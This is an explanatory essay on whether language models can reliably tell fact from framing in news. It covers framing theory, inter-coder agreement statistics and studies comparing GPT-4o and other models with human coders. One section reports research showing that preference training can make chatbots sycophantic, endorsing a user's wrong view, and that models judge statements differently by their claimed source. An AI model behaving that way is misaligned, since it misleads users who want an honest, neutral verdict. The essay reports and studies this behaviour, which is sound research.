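# Are language models reliable judges of fact versus framing in news?

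## What is the difference between fact and framing, and what would a reliable judge have to do?

Readers now ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whether a news story is factual, whether it is slanted and what it leaves out. They often treat the answers as neutral. These questions raise an older problem from communication research, which is how to distinguish what a story reports from how the writer presents it. A fact is, roughly, something that evidence can settle. Framing means selecting and stressing some aspects of an event so that readers favour one interpretation, and a writer can do it without saying anything false.

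Take an invented case. A city council votes to cut its library budget from $50 million to $46 million. Two reporters sit through the same meeting, and everything they write is true. Call the first piece the deficit story:

> The council voted 7–4 on Tuesday to trim library spending by 8 percent as it works to close a $30 million deficit. Library visits have fallen by a fifth since 2019. "We have to live within our means," said the finance chair. The budget avoids a rise in property tax.

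And the other the closures story:

> The council voted 7–4 on Tuesday to take $4 million from the city's libraries. Two branches will close in June, both in districts where a third of households have no internet at home. "Children will lose the only quiet room they have," said a librarian. The same budget keeps a $5 million subsidy for the stadium.

Neither paper made a factual error. But someone who reads only the deficit story will probably conclude that the council was careful with money, while someone who reads only the closures story will probably conclude that it balanced its budget in a way that hurt poor children.

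### Factual statements, opinions and the sentences in between

A factual statement is a sentence that evidence could show to be true or false. If a third reporter wrote that the budget had dropped to $36 million, the sentence would be factual in form even if the figure were wrong, because anyone could check it against the council's accounts. Mettler and Mondak (2024), in *Fact-opinion differentiation*, class "2 + 2 = 22" as an incorrect statement of fact, not an opinion. An opinion expresses a value, judgement or belief that evidence alone cannot settle, such as "the cut is too deep". Pew Research Center's 2018 report, *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News*, uses the same division. Its survey asked 5,035 American adults to sort statements by form, whether or not they thought them accurate.

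Some sentences fit neither category. Pew treated two of its statements as borderline, including the claim that voter fraud "has undermined the results of our elections". Evidence is relevant to that claim, but as Mettler and Mondak point out, people can disagree about when a result counts as undermined. Predictions, such as the librarian's remark about the quiet room, are also borderline because current data cannot settle them. Even specialists change their minds about how to classify a statement. Pew classed the statement that ISIS lost "a significant portion" of its territory in 2017 as factual. Mettler and Mondak kept that coding in their own survey but wrote that in retrospect they would call the statement borderline, since "significant" is a matter of judgement.

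### What a frame consists of

Researchers still use a definition of framing by the political communication scholar Robert Entman. Entman (1993) wrote in *Framing* that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make ...", where salient means noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. The selection promotes some combination of a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral evaluation and a remedy. Entman's example was the "cold war" frame in American foreign news, which presented certain civil wars as problems, communist rebels as their cause, atheistic aggression as the moral wrong and support for the other side as the remedy.

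The two library stories divide neatly along the same lines.

| Element | Deficit story | Closures story |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | A $30 million hole in the budget | Residents lose their nearest branch |
| Cause | Spending above income, on a service that fewer people use | The council's choice of priorities |
| Moral evaluation | Prudence | Unfairness to poorer families |
| Remedy | The cut itself, with no tax rise | Take the money from the stadium |

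No sentence in the closures story proposes taking money from the stadium. The reporter puts the subsidy next to the closures, and the reader infers the proposal. Entman allows for this, since he says a frame need not contain all four elements, one sentence can contain several, and many sentences contain none. Finding a frame in a text also does not prove that it influenced any reader, because salience depends partly on what readers already believe.

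Tone and lean are easy to confuse with an article's frame. *The Media Bias Detector* (Haider, Tohidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models, chiefly OpenAI's GPT-4o, to label hundreds of news articles a day, and defines both properties for American politics. Tone is how positive or negative the article is overall. Lean is how far it favours one political side, which here means how far it aligns, openly or by implication, with the concerns of Republicans or Democrats. The model scores each from −5 to +5. The closures story is negative in tone and would probably score as leaning Democratic. But a furious article about decades of municipal overspending would be just as negative and lean Republican, so a judge cannot reliably infer lean from tone.

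### Wording, emphasis and the choice of story

Communication scholars distinguish two kinds of framing. In equivalence framing, the writer puts the same information in different words, for example by saying that the libraries "keep 92 percent of their budget" or that they "lose 8 percent". *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) also includes changes of scale, such as describing $4 million a year as about $11,000 a day. The effects can be large. Entman describes an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. The safe option was chosen by 72 percent of people when it was described as saving 200 people, but by 22 percent when it was described as leading to 400 deaths.

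In emphasis framing, writers choose which true information to stress, such as the deficit or the closures, or the moral or the economic consequences. Most framing by journalists is of this kind, and it is most of what a reader would want a chatbot to notice. Some scholars would restrict the word "framing" to equivalence framing because it is the cleaner concept. Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025) argue in *Computational frame analysis revisited* that strictly equivalent wordings cover too few of the tactics reporters use. Even equivalent wordings can convey different information. As Brugman notes, a speaker who chooses to mention the two-thirds of voters in favour of a policy, rather than the third against, hints at their own position.

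Fact and framing both differ from the choice of which stories to run. Haider and colleagues cite the ten front-page articles that the *New York Times* ran about Hillary Clinton's emails in the eight days before the 2016 election. Each article could have been accurate and even-handed, and the editors would still have steered attention to that subject over others. A chatbot given only one article cannot detect this kind of selection. Selection and framing can also overlap. A reporter who covers the economy by focusing on high inflation and omitting high employment and rising wages could be described as framing the economy or as selecting facts about it, and Haider and colleagues do not insist on separating the two.

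### Why the line is hard to draw

Omission causes much of the difficulty because it leaves no false sentence for a fact-checker to mark. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated how some 13,000 Facebook posts affected people's willingness to take a COVID-19 vaccine. According to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), unflagged posts that encouraged doubt about vaccines, many of them factual, had 46 times the overall effect of posts that fact-checkers had flagged. The flagged posts had less effect because far fewer people saw them, although they persuaded more per viewing. These estimates come from survey responses and AI, not counts of people who skipped a dose, but with a factor of 46 they could be far off without changing which group had the larger effect. A release on EurekAlert!, the science news service, gives the example of a *Chicago Tribune* story headlined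 "A 'healthy' doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID-19 vaccine". Readers could infer a cause that the headline never asserted. Allen's other example is a true story from 2020 about military ballots in the trash, mostly votes for Donald Trump. The headline did not mention that there were nine ballots, seven of them for Trump.

A judge can catch an omission only if it has information that the story leaves out. The deficit story, for example, contains no hint that two branches are closing.

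Quotations raise a different difficulty because they can report a fact and convey an opinion at the same time. If a librarian said children would lose their quiet room, it is a fact that she said it, and a recording would prove it, but her statement is part prediction and part plea. A reporter can therefore convey an opinion by quoting someone who shares it, without stating it themselves. Haider and colleagues give quotations their own sentence label, alongside fact, opinion, borderline and other. They also record who is speaking and in what capacity, since a newspaper that keeps quoting one party's people tells its stories from their point of view.

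Balance can also mislead. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) sampled news articles on global warming from four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 relevant articles, 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural fluctuations explain it all. Another 35 percent presented both views but stressed the human contribution. This emphasis was closest to the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses the research. Reporters gave readers a wrong picture of the evidence by following the rules of their trade. Haider and colleagues concede that their system cannot detect this kind of false equivalence in a single article.

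When a dispute is about values, such as whether a city should protect its libraries or its taxpayers, it is reasonable to check whether the reporter gives equal weight to the best arguments on each side. So a judge has to work out whether a dispute depends on evidence before it can tell whether even-handed coverage is fair.

### Four jobs in one question

A reader who pastes in the closures story and asks "is this biased, or just the facts?" has handed over four separate jobs:

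1. Is each sentence factual in form? This takes the sentence, its context and a clear rule.
2. Is it true? This takes evidence from outside the story, such as the council's accounts or the minutes of the meeting.
3. How does the writer frame the event? This takes the whole text, and enough knowledge of the event to notice what is missing.
4. Which side does the story favour? This takes knowledge of the politics, meaning who wanted the cut and who opposed it.

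A reliable judge of the closures story would say that it is mostly factual, apart from the quotation, that its factual claims are true, that it frames the issue as an unfair choice of priorities, and that this framing favors the opponents of the cut. A chatbot that replies "yes, the article is factual" has done one or two of these four tasks, but the reader may easily assume it has done them all. Being good at one is weak evidence of being good at another. A model could correctly verify every figure in the deficit story without detecting that any branch was closing.

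### What a neutral arbiter would have to do

A neutral arbiter must meet four requirements to give a verdict that both the finance chair and the librarian would have reason to accept.

A reliable judge's verdicts have to be accurate. Verdicts on truth should match the world, but it is less obvious what verdicts on framing and lean should match. Haider and colleagues refuse to give articles or publishers a "bias score" because a score needs an unbiased reference point, and usually none exists. The practical substitute is to compare a model with human coders, people who label texts by written rules, so we also need to know how well coders agree with one another. Human coders are an imperfect standard, and Kunjar and colleagues warn that a coder can record the frame in their own head instead of the one in the text.

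A reliable judge must also give the same verdict whoever asks. It may explain that verdict differently to a councillor and to a child, but it must not tell one that the story is slanted and the other that it is fair.

A reliable judge must also give the same verdict whoever wrote the text. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral) assess 4,800 statements on social, political and health topics. The models agreed closely with one another when the source was hidden, but the agreement broke down when the researchers attributed the statements to another model or to a person of a particular nationality. The source should matter only when a judge cannot check a claim directly, because the outlet's track record is then legitimate evidence about whether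 the claim is true. That record shouldn't affect whether the judge classifies a sentence as factual in form or how it describes the framing.

Last, the judge has to give evidence that the reader can check, such as the slanted sentence, a fact the writer left out, or a source that exists and supports the point. Without such evidence, the reader has to trust the chatbot just as they would have had to trust the newspaper.

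A judge can easily be consistent without being accurate. A program that called every article "balanced" would treat all readers and authors alike, but it would have approved most of the coverage that Boykoff and Boykoff criticised.

### How a model arrives at a verdict

A language model judges slant with the same process it uses to write any other text. It turns the article and the question into numbers, computes how likely each possible next fragment of text is, picks one, and repeats until the answer is complete. It learned about bias from its training text, which includes many people's arguments about bias. Many chatbots can also search the web, which helps them check facts and find omissions. The order in which the model writes its answer also matters. Haider and colleagues have the model write an analysis of an article's lean before it gives a score, so that the score follows from the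 analysis, and they report that this makes the scores more consistent.

Developers then train the model further on human approval. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) describe the usual method in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. If the people comparing answers tend to like being agreed with, the chatbot can learn to agree.

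Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. In an idealised version of the training, the new probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the probability before training, $r$ is the score and $\beta$ is how hard the developers push. High-scoring answers gain at the expense of the others. So if answers that endorse a user's mistake score higher on average than answers that correct it, even a light push makes endorsement more common. The team tested general-knowledge questions in which the user suggests or defends a wrong answer, and on roughly 30 to 40 percent of them the scores favoured agreement. On most of the rest they favoured the correction.

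The human preference for agreeable answers looks mild. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human comparisons in October 2026. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the gap was often widest when the user was right.

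Verdicts on framing may be more susceptible to this shift than answers to quiz questions. Shapira and colleagues find that the size of the shift depends on $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's chance of agreeing before this training. That product is close to zero when the model is sure of its answer and largest when it is equally likely to agree or disagree. A model is likely to be sure that the budget fell to $46 million, but much less sure whether the closures story is unfair to the council. A reader who asks "isn't this a hit piece?" has also indicated which answer would please them.

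## How well do people agree on fact, opinion and framing?

Human coders are the practical standard for checking a chatbot's judgments about framing, but they disagree with one another, often badly. A model that agrees with a human coder 75 percent of the time could therefore be doing very well or rather poorly, depending on how often the coders agree with each other.

### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

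The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items that two coders label the same way. It overstates their reliability because two people who guess will also agree on some items, and on most items if both use one label far more than the other.

Suppose two coders sort 100 sentences into fact and opinion. Both say "fact" for 70 sentences and both say "opinion" for 10. On another 10 only the first coder says "fact", and on the last 10 only the second does. They agree on 80 percent. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects this for chance:

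$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Each coder labeled 80 sentences "fact" and 20 "opinion." If they had assigned those labels at random, both would have chosen "fact" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the sentences and "opinion" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent, so $p_e$ is 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, which means their agreement was a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect.

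Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

The observed disagreement $D_o$ is 0.20. The expected disagreement $D_e$ is the probability that two labels drawn at random, without replacement, from all 200 (160 "fact" and 40 "opinion") differ. This is 2 × 160 × 40 / (200 × 199), or about 0.322, which makes alpha 0.378. With two coders and no missing labels, alpha and kappa barely differ. Researchers who study framing mostly prefer alpha because it also works with more than two coders and with missing labels. Both measures fall below zero when coders agree less often than chance would predict.

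Kappa depends heavily on the mix of labels. If the coders had agreed on 40 facts and 40 opinions, with the same number of disputed sentences, chance agreement would have been 50 percent and kappa 0.60. Some researchers therefore report a variant called PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa), which for two labels is twice the proportion of agreement, minus one, and is 0.60 in both cases. Agreement on the original 100 sentences can thus be reported as 80 percent, 0.375, 0.378 or 0.60, so anyone who sees "an agreement of 0.6" in a paper has to check which statistic it is.

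### What counts as good agreement

Krippendorff advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.800 and to draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.800. The statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed a looser scale for kappa in 1977. They called values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect".

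These cut-offs are conventions, and Landis and Koch called their own divisions "clearly arbitrary". An alpha of 0.39 counts as fair agreement on their scale and as unusable data on Krippendorff's. How someone uses the labels matters more. A researcher counting how often 10,000 articles use an economic frame can tolerate a good deal of random error because much of it cancels out, but averaging doesn't help a reader who asks about one article.

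### How far coders agree about framing and bias

For *The Media Frames Corpus* (2015), Card, Boydstun and colleagues had 19 undergraduates label American newspaper articles on immigration, smoking and same-sex marriage. The codebook listed 15 general frames, including "economic", "morality" and "fairness and equality". The students chose one main frame for each article and highlighted the passages that signalled each frame they found.

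More recent teams have asked narrower questions. Mahmoud, Solopova and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Temporal Framing in the News*, searched English and German articles for sentences that use time to persuade, for example by evoking nostalgia or urgency. They count a sentence saying that inflation has risen for years, "signaling policy failure", but not one reporting that inflation rose by 2 percent in 2024. Mohanty, Sabadyn and colleagues (2026), in *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage*, asked two experts which of nine frames appeared in each of 200 articles about the Russo-Ukrainian war.

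Two further datasets deal with loaded or manipulative language, which overlaps with framing but is not the same. For SemEval-2023 Task 3, a competition to detect frames and persuasion techniques automatically, about 40 coders labelled about 1,600 articles in six languages. *Holistic Inter-Annotator Agreement and Corpus Coherence Estimation* (Stefanovitch and Piskorski, 2023) reports how well they agreed on 23 persuasion techniques, such as appeals to fear. Its agreement figure does not cover the competition's frame labels. The other dataset, BABE, was first released in 2021 and contains sentences from American news sites. *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE* (Spinde, Plank and colleagues, 2022) describes how coders judged whether each sentence was biased and whether it was factual, opinionated or mixed.

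| Source | What coders judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Card and colleagues | Exact passages that signal a frame | alpha 0.08 to 0.23, depending on the issue |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Whether a sentence has any temporal frame | alpha 0.605 English, 0.720 German |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Which of eight temporal frames it has (mean) | alpha 0.494 English, 0.588 German |
| Mohanty and colleagues | Which of nine frames an article has (mean) | PABAK 0.71 (85.7 percent agreement) |
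| Stefanovitch and Piskorski | Persuasion techniques | alpha 0.342 |
| Spinde and colleagues, trained coders | Whether a sentence is biased | alpha 0.39 |
| Spinde and colleagues, trained coders | Factual, opinionated or mixed | alpha 0.46 |

Only one alpha here, the German figure for spotting any temporal frame, reaches even Krippendorff's lower threshold. Agreement on media bias was lower in an earlier dataset of news articles about a single event, for which Spinde and colleagues cite an alpha of −0.05.

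*Decoding News Narratives* (Pastorino, Sivakumar and Moosavi, 2024) reports agreement of 0.60 on the main frame of an article in the Media Frames Corpus. Agreement falls sharply when coders have to mark the passages that express the frame. Card and colleagues consider the passage-level statistic too harsh because their codebook gave little guidance on where a highlighted passage should start and stop. In their example, a *Denver Post* editorial on immigration, two coders agreed perfectly on which parts used an economic frame, but one labelled the opening paragraph "policy prescription" and the other "public opinion".

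The 0.71 for war coverage is far higher than the other scores, but it is a PABAK, which does not correct for how rare most frames are. In about 66 percent of the judgements, both experts agreed that a frame was absent. Pooling the nine frames and assuming that the disagreements split evenly, ordinary kappa would be around 0.64. That is still respectable, but agreement varied widely between frames. The experts agreed 93 percent of the time on whether an article used a "public opinion" frame and 74 percent of the time on "politics".

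Even a high agreement figure may reflect agreement about topic rather than framing. Pastorino and colleagues repeat a criticism that the broad categories of the Media Frames Corpus confuse frames with topics. For example, two coders could reasonably label both library stories "economic" and agree perfectly without noticing that one story presents the cut as prudent and the other as unfair.

### Why the same task gives different figures

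BABE allows an unusually direct comparison between trained coders and crowd workers, people paid online for small tasks, because Spinde and colleagues had trained coders label 1,700 sentences that crowd workers had already labelled. The trained coders agreed with each other more, with an alpha of 0.39 for bias, against 0.21 for the crowd workers, and 0.46 for the factual-or-opinion question, against 0.26. By majority vote, the crowd workers called 60 percent of the sentences biased, while the trained coders called 44 percent biased. The crowd workers also marked more than twice as many individual words as biased.

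*An Interdisciplinary Approach for the Automated Detection and Visualization of Media Bias* (2021), by BABE's lead author, concludes that crowd workers struggle with the concept of media bias even when they have detailed instructions. That may be right, but the comparison between crowd workers and "experts" changed the procedure as well as the people. The "experts" were master's students with high grades and at least six months' experience of the subject. They had much fuller guidelines than the crowd, and they met weekly with the researchers for their first three weeks to discuss their decisions. The researchers kept labels only if coders could explain them, and discarded all of one coder's work. Some of the extra agreement surely comes from better reading, but some comes from the group learning to answer in the same way, and alpha cannot separate the two.

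Experience with news does not guarantee agreement either. Most of the SemEval coders were media analysts or experts in linguistics, and they had 60 pages of guidelines. Stefanovitch and Piskorski found that some of the analysts used background knowledge to judge whether a passage was manipulative, which the guidelines forbade, and that some confused persuasion with falsehood. Analysts who know a claim is false find it hard to label only its rhetoric. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.415 in the stronger group of coders, 0.250 in the weaker group, and 0.588 between the two people who resolved disputes.

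Sometimes agreement depends most on which annotators are paired. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) concerns enthymemes, arguments that leave a premise or the conclusion unstated. Alpha ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 across batches of text, although the task and guidelines were the same. The high-scoring and low-scoring batches differed in who had coded them, not in topic. A study that used only the best-matched pair would have reported "substantial" agreement.

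Practice improves agreement. In the Media Frames Corpus, agreement on immigration articles was significantly higher in the last stage of the project than in the first, although only one coder worked on both. By the last stage, the codebook was more developed and coders were getting regular feedback on where they disagreed. Researchers can also raise agreement by asking an easier question. Mahmoud and colleagues had coders ignore quotations and indirect speech because the coders kept disagreeing about whether the persuasive voice belonged to the journalist or the person quoted. That rule is sensible for building a dataset, but in the closures story it would exclude the librarian's remark about the quiet room, which accounts for much of the story's persuasive effect.

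The highest agreement figure comes from discussion. In the supplement to the Media Frames Corpus, Card and colleagues took articles on which two coders disagreed about the main frame and had both that pair and a second pair settle the disputes. Agreement between the pairs was 0.78. But the second pair could see the first pair's choices, and the calculation counted as settled every article on which the original coders had agreed. The figure shows that people can resolve disputes fairly consistently, but not that two fresh pairs reading the same articles would agree that often.

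### How ordinary readers do

Most people who paste an article into a chatbot have never been trained to label statements as fact or opinion. Pew's 2018 survey gave respondents five factual statements, five opinions and two borderline statements. Only 26 percent classified all five factual statements correctly, and 35 percent classified all five opinions correctly. A majority got at least three of five right in each set, but random guessing would achieve that half the time on each set.

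The mistakes differed by party. Among Democrats, 89 percent recognised "President Barack Obama was born in the United States" as a factual statement, compared with 63 percent of Republicans. The statement that a $15 minimum wage is "essential" for the economy is an opinion, but 37 percent of Democrats and 17 percent of Republicans called it factual.

Mettler and Mondak later asked 2,500 Americans to classify 12 statements as fact or opinion, and nearly half did no better than chance. They separate plain error, which comes from not knowing or not thinking, from partisan error, which favours one's own side. People with more education and more knowledge of current events were more accurate. Those more hostile toward the other party made more partisan errors, as they tended to see their own side as stating facts and the other side as voicing opinions.

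This distinction matters to anyone who wants to use human labels as a standard. Plain errors scatter, so a majority vote among enough coders removes most of them. Partisan errors within a party all point the same way, so a majority vote among ten coders from that party will preserve them and make them look like consensus.

### Human judges are biased too

People are especially poor at judging whether coverage is fair to their own side. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed Stanford students the same American television reports on the 1982 massacre of Palestinian refugees in Beirut. Pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students each thought the reports were biased against their own side and expected them to turn neutral viewers against it.

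The students applied different standards to the same evidence, and they also seemed to perceive different content in the programmes. Pro-Israeli viewers estimated that more than half of the references to Israel were unfavourable, while pro-Arab viewers put the share at about a quarter. Psychologists now call this the hostile media effect. A supporter of the finance chair who reads even a balanced article about the libraries may sincerely report that it favours the librarian.

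A party's name can bias trained coders. In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts* (2018), the political scientists Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik and Thomas Meyer gave ten coders 200 statements about immigration from election manifestos, with party labels attached at random. The coders used the labels as a shortcut and were more likely to call a statement favourable to immigration if it carried the name of a party known for that view. Because the labels were random, the wording cannot explain the difference. When Card and colleagues built the Media Frames Corpus, they guarded against this kind of bias by removing the source, author and date from every article before coders saw it.

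Professional fact-checkers ought to agree more, since they judge truth rather than framing and have evidence to work with. Studies of their agreement reach different conclusions. Chloe Lim compared the American outlets PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker in *Checking How Fact-Checkers Check* (2018). The two outlets rarely examined the same statement, and when they did, kappa was only about 0.5. They agreed much less on claims in the middle of the scale than on clear truths and falsehoods. Sian Lee and colleagues, in *"Fact-checking" Fact Checkers* (2023), matched 749 claims that both PolitiFact and the rumour-checking site Snopes had rated. The two sites gave identical ratings to 521 of these, about 70 percent. But after the researchers allowed for small differences between the rating scales, only one real contradiction remained.

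Both results can be true because fact-checkers seldom contradict each other on whether a claim is basically right, but often differ on whether a misleading claim is "half true" or "mostly false". Choosing between those ratings involves weighing what the speaker left out or implied, which is partly a judgment about framing.

### What standard is fair for a model

The common practice is to score a model against reference labels, usually a majority vote of the coders, and to report accuracy or an F1 score, which combines how many flagged items were right with how many right items were flagged. Errors in those labels limit the score. Go back to the two coders who agreed on 80 percent of sentences. Assume that every sentence has a right answer and that the coders are equally good and make independent mistakes. If each is wrong with probability $e$, then they agree when both are right or both are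 wrong:

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.80$$

This gives $e$ of about 0.113, so each coder is right roughly 89 percent of the time. A model that never made a mistake would score 89 percent against either of them. A model exactly as good as the coders would score 80 percent, which could be misread as an error rate of one in five. It is worth paying for three such coders, because using their majority vote raises the flawless model's score to about 96 percent.

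Agreement between humans is a fairer benchmark because it reflects the difficulty of the task. Mohanty and colleagues used this benchmark for stance, meaning whether a sentence is for or against a given person or country. Their two human coders reached a kappa of 0.77 with each other. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model from December 2024, reached 0.62 with one coder and 0.58 with the other. The model agreed with the coders noticeably less than they agreed with each other, even though 0.62 would count as "substantial" agreement on its own.

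Comparisons between models and people often favor the model, because researchers measure the model's agreement with the majority vote but measure people's agreement with one another in pairs. The majority vote contains fewer random errors than any one person's labels, so it is easier to agree with. Researchers should compare both the model and the people with the same kind of labels.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this idea into a procedure, which needs at least three coders and about 50 to 100 items. Set one coder aside. For each item, check whether the model or the absent coder agrees with more of the remaining coders. Let $\rho^f$ be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the absent coder, and $\rho^h$ the share on which the coder does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both. Then test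 statistically whether

$$\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the fact that people cost more than models. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 when the people are crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled coders and 0.2 for experts. Repeat this with each coder set aside in turn, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

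One of the study's ten datasets consists of yes-or-no questions about frames in climate articles. Its four skilled coders agreed with each other 79 percent of the time, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.57. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, each beat all four coders. Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, beat only one and failed the test. So replacing a coder with GPT-4o on these questions would have been defensible two years ago. But the questions were narrow and already written out, and answering them is much easier than noticing, unprompted, what the closures story leaves out.

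The test also shows that a raw score reveals little on its own. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed despite matching only 39 percent of majority labels on a task with 16 categories, where the crowd workers hardly agreed. GPT-4o matched 68 percent of the labels when comparing pairs of chatbot conversations, but failed because the human experts were more consistent.

Newer models do not pass on every dataset. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a successor to the earlier test that works even when different people have labelled different items. It takes three human labels for each item and replaces one with the model's. The model passes if the panel's agreement drops by no more than a tenth of the original disagreement. If the human panel has an alpha of 0.50, for example, the mixed panel may fall to 0.45. Omar and colleagues tried 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6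 Terra, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 35 percent of cases with a standard prompt that asks them to reason step by step, and in 47 percent when each used the prompt that suited it best. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets. None of the datasets tests the framing of news, and results varied so much between them that a pass on one is a poor guide to performance on another.

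Inconsistent human coders make either test less trustworthy. Calderon and colleagues warn that researchers could deliberately pick such coders so that the model beats them, and ask researchers to publish human agreement figures alongside their results. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that a model answering at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, and they advise against running the test when agreement is below 0.2. The crowd workers who labelled the BABE sentences for bias had an agreement of 0.21, just above that threshold.

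A bias that the model shares with the coders is harder to deal with, because agreement stays high despite it. The flawless model in the worked example scored 89 percent against one coder, but a model that made the same mistakes as that coder and no others would score 100. If everyone on a panel supports the library cut, they may all call the deficit story neutral and the closures story slanted. Their alpha would be perfect, and a model with the same bias would match every label. Omar and colleagues acknowledge shared bias as a limitation of every test that relies on human labels. They also simulated a pool of coders split into a larger and a smaller group with different views. A model that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the pool.

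They suggest running the test separately within each group. For the library stories, at least three coders would side with the finance chair and at least three with the librarian, and the model would have to be an acceptable substitute on both panels. A model can pass both where the panels agree, and its verdict can then reasonably be treated as more than one side's view. But if the panels disagree sharply, no single answer can satisfy both, and a vote of all six coders would end in a tie.

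## Can models tell factual statements from opinion?

Language models given clear definitions separate factual statements from opinion about as consistently as trained coders do. Without definitions they do noticeably worse, partly because "opinion" has several reasonable meanings and the user hasn't specified one. The best evidence that models can match coders comes from the Media Bias Detector, which Haider and colleagues run on American news. The evidence that they do worse without definitions comes mostly from a competition called CheckThat!.

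### How the Media Bias Detector labels an article

Five times a day, the system takes a snapshot of the homepages of 21 news publishers, including the Associated Press, Fox News and the *Guardian*, and selects the most prominent articles on each. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then receives the full text of each article as a numbered list of sentences, without the publisher's name. It gets the full text because the meaning of a sentence often depends on the sentences around it. The model labels each sentence "fact", "opinion", "borderline", "quote" or "other", where "borderline" means that the sentence mixes reporting with interpretation or evaluation. It also records whether each sentence is positive, negative or neutral and which party it mentions. Finally, it classes the whole article as a news report, a news analysis or an opinion piece, and scores its lean and tone.

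Haider and colleagues never ask the model whether a claim is true, so a sentence with a false figure still counts as a "fact". A high score for labelling facts is therefore no evidence that a model can spot false claims. The system gathers the "fact" sentences from different publishers' coverage of one event, groups near-identical ones, and has a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, summarise each group as one of the event's key facts. If several outlets printed the same wrong figure for the library cut, the system could list it as a key fact.

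The system does not give "bias scores", which would need an unbiased reference point. This choice follows from a similar separation, since two readers who disagree about the economy can still agree that an article is gloomy and helps the Republicans. Of the ten publishers the system covered in 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* came out as the most neutral, which Haider and colleagues attribute largely to its heavy coverage of business.

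Judging political lean is still partly subjective. GPT-4o tends to score articles that support social justice movements as leaning Democratic, even when they neither endorse nor criticise a party. That is a defensible description of American politics, but a reader could easily take it as an accusation. Haider and colleagues also decided not to code the lean of single sentences, because those ratings did not appear reliable. People request this kind of rating when they paste one sentence into a chatbot and ask whether it is slanted.

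### How closely GPT-4o matched human coders

Three people independently labelled each sample. Haider and colleagues averaged the agreement between each pair of people, then averaged the model's agreement with each person. This comparison is fair because the model's score isn't raised by comparing it with a majority vote. For lean and tone, the researchers used Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings have a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

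| Judgement | Sample | Measure | Between people | Model with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence type | 1,011 sentences | kappa | 0.574 | 0.603 |
| Sentence tone | 1,011 sentences | kappa | 0.494 | 0.508 |
| Party mentioned | 1,011 sentences | kappa | 0.731 | 0.685 |
| Article type | 50 articles | kappa | 0.518 | 0.577 |
| Article lean | 50 articles | correlation | 0.756 | 0.800 |
| Article tone | 50 articles | correlation | 0.772 | 0.786 |

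The sentences came from 25 of the 50 articles. GPT-4o's lean scores were also stable. When the team ran the same prompt five times on 50 articles, scores from different runs correlated at 0.99, and 35 articles got the same score every time.

On five of the six judgements, GPT-4o agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with one another. These results are good, but they support a narrower conclusion than "GPT-4o is as good as a human coder".

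The samples are small, particularly for whole articles. The 95 percent confidence interval for article type runs from 0.368 to 0.665 between people and from 0.435 to 0.711 for the model, so the model could be clearly better than a person or somewhat worse. Overlapping intervals neither prove equivalence nor rule out a real difference, though Haider and colleagues call all the differences statistically indistinguishable on that basis. For the party mentioned, where the model did worse, the intervals are 0.701 to 0.761 between people and 0.653 to 0.717 for the model. If the two estimates are independent, the gap is about 2.05 standard errors, just past the usual threshold for significance. To show equivalence, the team would have needed to name the largest gap they could accept and then show that the true gap was very probably smaller.

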